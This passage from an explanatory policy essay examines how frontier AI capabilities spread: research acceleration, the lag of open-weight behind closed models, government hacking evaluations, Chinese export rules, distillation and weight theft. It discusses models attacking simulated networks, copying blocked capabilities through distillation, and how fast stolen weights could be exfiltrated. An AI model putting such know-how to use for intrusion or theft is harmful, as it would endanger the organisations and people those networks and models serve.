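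If METR is right, AI must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI does not automatically give them more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Each step in the estimate is rough,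 and people are bad at judging their own productivity, but a company with anything like this advantage would be hard to catch.

METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But Anthropic did this to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks it has something worth copying.

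*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computation available for experiments. When researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, their company has a strong reason to buy them more computation. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. If he is right, the acceleration is less likely to be self-reinforcing, but small developers are no better off, since they can't afford the experiments either.

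The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more interesting objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic was just getting the same one-off gain about a year later. That would fit the lower figure for all developers, because much of the industry's speed-up would have come before October 2025. It would also mean that METR's finding shows a rich follower catching up, after taking about a year to get the full benefit of a leader's advance.

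Even if AI is responsible, followers can benefit too. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to most of their models, so a rival's engineers can use them. The leaders still have a stronger model that they haven't released yet, and more chips to run it on.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's published measurements show an even sharper break, but in a different quantity, pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

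OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the numbers for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not show that AI progress sped up sevenfold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the break may have appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.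 Catching up after such a delay would produce this kind of break in the chart. gw treats this as the default explanation until a better one is found, not as an established fact.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures. He also wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, as 机器之心 recounts, and this matters more for diffusion than the loss figures do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that in a single training run.

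In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) concludes that this helps followers and makes it much harder to contain AI by watching large computing clusters. Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would have let developers publish their methods, on the theory that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that the statement covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more.

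But a follower needs the methods as well as the chips. In the formula, f_a is different for each developer, and Kaplan was describing Anthropic's. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because a company needs huge amounts of it for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning. A training run can thus be fairly cheap even when finding out how to do it costs billions, which makes a stolen or leaked method very valuable to a follower.

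Some methods probably spread more easily than others. A departing employee can remember a trick for training a network more efficiently, but nobody could memorize Anthropic's thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are in effect practice tasks with automatic marking. If Patel and Han's finding about data holds for the largest models, much of what followers lack is material like this, which is too large to memorize. They could still copy some of the results by distillation without learning the method.

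We can roughly estimate the effect of secrecy. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, and that followers learn each method d years after the leader. A follower then needs g^d times as much computation as the leader used to match the leader's current model. If g is 6 and the delay is one year, the follower needs 6 times as much, which a rich rival might be able to afford. If the leader begins making two years of progress in one, g rises to 36, and with the same one-year delay the follower needs 36 times as much.

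Faster research at the top puts the frontier further out of small developers' reach, but it brings older capabilities within reach sooner, as long as they still learn the methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, a small developer waits 2.2 years for its $5 million flaw-finder, or 3.0 years if secrecy delays the methods by a year. If methods improve 36-fold a year, the wait is only 2.1 years even with that delay.

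### Catching up and falling behind at once

Growing budgets widen the gap further. In the slower case described earlier, methods improve sixfold a year and reach the small developer a year late. On the day the leader first trains the flaw-finder, it spends 100 times as much as the small developer and its methods are 6 times as efficient, which gives it a 600-fold advantage in what researchers call effective compute. In this example, the leader's training budget then grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total computing bill has, while the small developer's stays at $5 million.

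Three years later the small developer trains its own flaw-finder. By then the leader's budget is about 63 times as large as it was, and its advantage has grown from 600-fold to about 38,000-fold. A small company can now afford a capability that used to cost half a billion dollars, even though small companies are further behind than ever.

The leader's models won't be thousands of times better, since each extra unit of computation usually improves a model less than the last. No one can quadruple a budget every year for long, either. If the money runs out or the leader's models stop improving, followers start to close the gap. And if any company that has the capability publishes its model's weights, the small developer can have it that same day without spending the $5 million.

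## How far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones

The small developer will probably get a flaw-finder much sooner by waiting for another company to publish one than by training its own. On most measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by two to seven months. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The estimates differ partly because people test different abilities and count the days differently.

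### Calculating a lag

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example because its dates are clear. Moonshot began selling it through its API on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that it scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days.

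By December 3 the lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag at release measures how long open-weight models took to reach a given level, while the later figure measures how long ago closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The later figure grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Suppose a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release. The figure would climb from 64 days to 154 before each drop and would average 109, so two researchers could accurately report very different lags for the same models.

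The lag also depends on the end date. If Raschka had counted to the day Moonshot started selling access, it would have been 52 days. In the 12 days between then and Raschka's end date, anyone could use the model, but Moonshot could still have withdrawn it.

Not every closed capability will necessarily become downloadable after 64 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with a score of 368, and no downloadable model had reached that level by then.

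### General measures

Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. These lags show no obvious trend, since the Llama model came out in 2024 and was almost as close to the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them from many random resamples of the test results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it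 came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used METR's estimates of how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model fails it half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length is about 12 hours. The task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long.

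Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. That seems unlikely, since developers who are behind get some of their speed from copying the leader.

The lag varies widely between kinds of work, which an average can hide. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered in first place in a contest where people vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it, so it had no lag there. On professional office work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The developers ran most of these tests themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of studies, also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about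 seven months behind.

### Government tests of hacking ability

Governments have mostly worried about hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute made its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or web security. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, while eight normally need an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which according to Import AI (2026) was 4.3 months older. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five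 months older. Import AI places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so its lag could be 5 to 8.5 months. Researchers can compare an open-weight model only with released closed models, and there may be none at exactly its level.

AISI then tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking.

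AISI concluded from these two tests that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It is less confident in the network result because it has only a few such networks.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help if the model occasionally got lucky, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

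Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model tries to turn a flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious level of attack on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

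A wide gap in scores can reflect a short lag if the leaders pulled away only recently. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and that GPT-5.5 soon managed 2 of 10. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 runs in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, but by then the best closed models could complete it in 6 or 7 of 10.

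In October, Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. It published the result a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale.

Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI found that the model still did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between freely downloadable and closed models "has broadly held".

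Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network without a password, Kimi succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none, though their average progress was similar. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network in 12 attempts. With so few attempts, Kimi's slightly better results could easily be luck. Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, though it is nearly five if counted to the day the weights were released.

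### Why the answers differ

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | A trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
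| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.5 to 5 months |

The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tasks. In CAISI's tests, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 89.3% on general knowledge, just behind GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Easy tests can hide differences because strong models all score near the maximum. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a high-school mathematics competition, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8. Such tests can also hide differences between closed models. Epoch AI explains that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that this was hard to see on tests where both were close to full marks.

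Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. On a public test of software engineering, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the two models scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The private test may be harder, which would make a difference between the models easier to see. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its four-month figure may be too low for this reason.

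The Decoder suggests another reason a model might do well in general but badly at hacking. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. This could explain Kimi K3's results, but not every open-weight model lags further behind in hacking than it does overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

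Testers also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI did no special tuning for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Both institutes tested closed models with some or all safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions would often refuse a criminal's request, so an open-weight model may be the first to give that criminal the capability, however far it trails the closed models.

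Raising a model's token limit can improve its results more than months of progress would. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the lag of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, at 5.7 months. It also reports that when researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for each hacking task it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings. Since the recent doubling time was 5.7 months, the higher limit was equivalent to about ten months of progress, though some of the gain may come from giving the model a second try only at the tasks it had failed. Tight limits especially hurt models that use many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi produced 150 million tokens of output on the firm's own set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

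The lag tends to be longer on long tasks than on short ones, as it was for GLM-5.2. That model kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Poor recall might be part of the problem for some models. Mozilla reports that when models had to find several facts scattered through a million-token text, DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%.

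All of these lags start at the closed model's public release, so they ignore the unreleased models that the leaders already have. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, followers who match it four months after its release are seven months behind the company. People worried about criminals can reasonably count from the public release, since criminals couldn't use the model before then unless they stole it. A government comparing its own country's developers with a rival's should count from when each side's models first existed, released or not.

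The lag is even longer for anyone who wants to run a model on a single machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, which would take up 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than any gaming chip's memory. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A 2025 study on Epoch AI's list found that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

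### Jumps, and dangers other than hacking

The steady lag shows that open-weight developers have kept up with an advancing frontier. They also seem to have matched at least one big jump. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached that higher level on simulated networks. It is less clear whether it has done so in exploit development, because Kimi K3 had been furthest behind there and AISI's December comparison didn't test it.

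By then the closed models had improved sharply again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both models broke into the network that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had failed to breach. The network has no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. That is a reasonable guess from past lags, but developers of open-weight models might find the methods behind this improvement harder to copy, or need more chips than they have.

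The lag also depends on whether a few companies choose to publish their models. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If Chinese companies had published nothing that autumn, the lag that day would have been roughly twice as long, even though no one's technical ability would have changed.

A constant lag can also mean a growing gap in ability. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle started doubling twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would put them at tasks three times as long as open-weight models could handle, up from 1.74 times. Each open-weight release would then bring a bigger increase in the capabilities anyone can download.

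A government can't use any of these figures to work out how far open-weight models trail in biology. AISI says its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities. Helping someone grow a virus requires different knowledge from breaking into a network, and a developer could leave much of the virology out of the training data while keeping everything about code.

The lag might also matter less in biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions at the start of 2024. Even if open-weight models were 18 months behind in biology, they would have reached that level by mid-2025. But answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen, and the government tests of open-weight models provide little evidence about the harder task. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of its sensitive biological questions than American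 models did, and in more detail, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right.

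## How capabilities leave the companies that develop them

Open-weight models stay within a few months of the best closed ones only because somebody keeps publishing them. The diffusion thesis assumes that some company with a given capability will always release it openly, lose it through distillation or theft of the weights or the methods behind them, or be matched by a rival that independently builds something equally good.

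### What people get when a company publishes weights

Anyone who downloads a published model needs only the hardware to run it, though Webster notes that the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth to run at full capacity. Smaller users can rent a model from a company that hosts it.

Downloading a model usually doesn't give people the means to build the next one. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data details that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If Moonshot stopped publishing, people could keep using and modifying Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few could train its successor. Rivals do learn some of the methods, though. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, many Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports along with their weights.

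Open release clearly contributes a lot to the spread of AI capabilities. OpenRouter passes users' requests on to many companies' models, and Mozilla found that eight of the ten models used most on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. These figures leave out people who use OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so the open-weight share of all AI use is probably much smaller.

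### Why companies give away expensive models

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has started publishing the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Chinese developers let other companies host their models partly because they are short of chips. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. A company in that position loses little by letting others host its model, since it couldn't have served those customers anyway. It may even make money from them. Webster says that Moonshot seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that run its models, and that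 Alibaba now does the same.

Giving models away may also cost Chinese companies less than it seems. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) surveys five explanations, which could all be true, and begins with the fact that Chinese models cost far less to train than American ones. Publishing models can also attract attention. DeepSeek became famous this way, and Webster thinks other start-ups saw how such attention could help them find investors and staff.

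Other companies give the model away to sell something else. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's expansion in telecoms: the weights are free, but customers come to depend on the products around them. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing. *Two Loops* (USCC, March 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide use also helps developers improve their models, which then attracts more users.

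The Chinese government benefits as well. Cheung and Wang (2026) say in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to design their products around and help make up for the country's shortage of computing power. According to leading Chinese AI founders, that shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. Webster adds that cheap, capable open models hurt the American companies that charge high prices for closed ones.

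Some American companies publish weights too. Amazon has released Ergo, and Meta has released Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin cites as small enough for a personal device. In early October 2026 the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each query. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run models themselves, whoever made them.

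Reflection is counting on customers who don't want to depend on a few suppliers. Its head of AI governance writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Reflection has an interest in this argument, but the suspension of two Claude models in June showed that customers can suddenly lose access to a supplier's models.

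Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind, little known or short of chips. Alibaba has far more computing capacity than the start-ups, and earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster thinks it did this for business reasons. Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its best models with Qwen 3.8. But The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a warning from the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese developers won't always be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

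If a shortage of chips encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, US export controls on chips may be making Chinese models more open, even as they make them weaker.

### Whether Beijing will let them continue

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source". He also called for security and "controllability", and ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. For this reason, Webster disagrees with people who took the call for open source to mean that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

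The Chinese government was considering restrictions at the time. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models (Center for a New American Security, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier system in which companies can freely publish models with basic capabilities, must submit frontier models for a security review and must keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

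Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will push Beijing to act, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and could probably trace anyone who used AI to organise a revolt. Hacking is a more plausible reason, since criminals could turn a Chinese model on Chinese companies. But they would also need skill and computing power, so a better model might not worry officials much. Proof that AI could help someone make a new pathogen might worry them more, but the government could still require safer training data rather than ban open release.

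He also suggests that Chinese officials may feel safe because China is behind. If American models reach dangerous capabilities about six months earlier, Beijing can see what goes wrong and block the next Chinese release in time. They would lose that reassurance if a Chinese company took the lead, so China's policy on open weights may depend on a lag that the policy helps to keep short.

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the details. Companies would need a licence to export a model if it meets any one of three conditions:

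- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on leading public tests at the time of export

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), so a model of its size would need a licence.

The draft treats open-source releases leniently, but it fully exempts only technology that is already public. A company that wants to publish a new model above the thresholds would get an automatic licence. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson promises approval more or less as soon as the company applies. The licensing would apply to the transfer of weights, so foreigners could still use any of the models through an API, website or app without a licence.

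AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for technology that helps find software flaws. The reach of these controls depends on whether officials apply the restrictions to general-purpose models, since a good programming model can write some malicious code and find some software flaws.

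The draft was open for comment until November 15, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it came out. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, announced on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models. The new rules didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the roughly 3 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

Still, the government would now have a licensing system it could tighten, where before it had only informal pressure and its general powers. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of models, but is not doing so. So far the evidence fits that view better than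 it fits either a ban or a firm commitment to openness.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation spreads a capability without anyone handing over weights. A weaker model, usually called the student, learns to imitate the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn a good way of solving programming problems even if its developer does not know how the teacher learned it.

The student's developer still needs a decent model to start from, chips and people who know how to train it. The student also learns mainly what the teacher is allowed to show, which may be why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at general work. Copying answers doesn't teach a developer how to build the next teacher. A developer that relied entirely on distillation would have to wait for each new model to go on sale, and could learn nothing from the stronger models that leading companies don't release.

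American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, calls such distillation a form of intellectual property theft. In July 2026 the dispute centred on Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable and had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. If he is right about both, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of what a Chinese company can do without American models and chips.

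CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Moonshot was defended by American technology companies that had signed the July letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models. They rejected the charge that Kimi was based on stolen material, arguing that every major developer uses distillation and that narrow legal and commercial rules could deal with any unlawful copying. Distillation can be legitimate, as when a developer uses its own large model to train a smaller one. But distilling another company's model can breach a contract, so the fact that the technique is common doesn't settle whether Moonshot used it properly.

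In October Anthropic reported that others had tried to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to Zhou, the company changed its service to reveal less of the models' reasoning and built a system to detect suspicious use. It also cut the usage limits of suspected copiers, banned tens of thousands of accounts and charged for some malicious requests. Anthropic says that because of these measures, people could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning. A copier would then need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount, while trying not to get caught.

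These defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says the detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applied to a million honest customers, the system could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic also gave up some revenue and spent a lot of engineering time. It asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because copiers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

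Nobody has shown how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Brookings thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but can improve a model only to a limited extent. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance offers some support for this view, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks even though Anthropic blocks such requests. Kimi could still have learned from Claude how to carry out long tasks in general, which would also help with hacking.

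Anthropic's new defences should provide a better test of how important distillation is. If it is important and the defences work, open-weight models trained after October 2026 should fall further behind, especially in the kinds of work where their developers had copied Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to show whether this will happen.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the stolen model may be one the company has never released. The thief still needs chips to run it. In 2024 CNAS wrote that closed developers were investing vast resources to prevent such theft. That investment shows they take the threat seriously, but it is weak evidence that they could stop a foreign intelligence agency. Companies also have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so outsiders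 have little information with which to judge it.

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. The leak shows how risky it is to give copies to many people, but weights are harder to steal when a company keeps them on its own servers.

The size of a model's file makes it somewhat harder to steal. A model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.5 terabytes, or 12 trillion bits. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 139 days, giving its security staff much longer to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a disk, and smaller models would take less time to copy.

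How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it secret, both to preserve its advantage and to avoid getting caught. The model would then have one new, powerful holder but spread no further. A criminal or an angry employee might instead post it online. Because spies have no reason to announce a success, the lack of public leaks is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model.

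Stolen methods can be more useful than stolen weights to a rival that already has plenty of chips. Weights gradually go out of date, but a rival that understands the methods can use them to train its next model, with less computation than it would need if the methods had stayed secret. It might also be able to learn the methods by hiring the leading company's staff instead of hacking.

### Reaching the same capability independently

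Sometimes a rival develops the same capability itself, without taking anything from the original company. It knows from the news that the capability is possible, and perhaps reads the published research, but it has to supply its own chips, data and staff. This is the most expensive way for a capability to spread, and also the hardest to prevent, because better security doesn't help.

In the clearest recent case, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it trusted, so OpenAI had little chance to distil it. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did almost as well at hacking AISI's simulated company network. The most likely explanation is that both companies were already working on similar improvements.

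Chinese developers have also made their own discoveries. Brookings cites research papers whose innovations American AI researchers recognise as genuine, and the large number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably pushed Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods, many of which they published.

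Chinese AI founders say they are about two years behind in computing power, but their best models trail by only months. Better methods probably explain part of the difference, and distillation and chips obtained despite export controls may also contribute. These contributions are hard to separate because a company may train a single model using a rival's outputs, methods from another's papers and good ideas of its own.

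### How many publishers it takes

When a thief or a rival obtains a capability, usually only one more organisation has it. The general public gets it only when somebody publishes a model that has it. For a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, a single release is enough to make it public, whether the publisher is a leading company or a small one three years behind.

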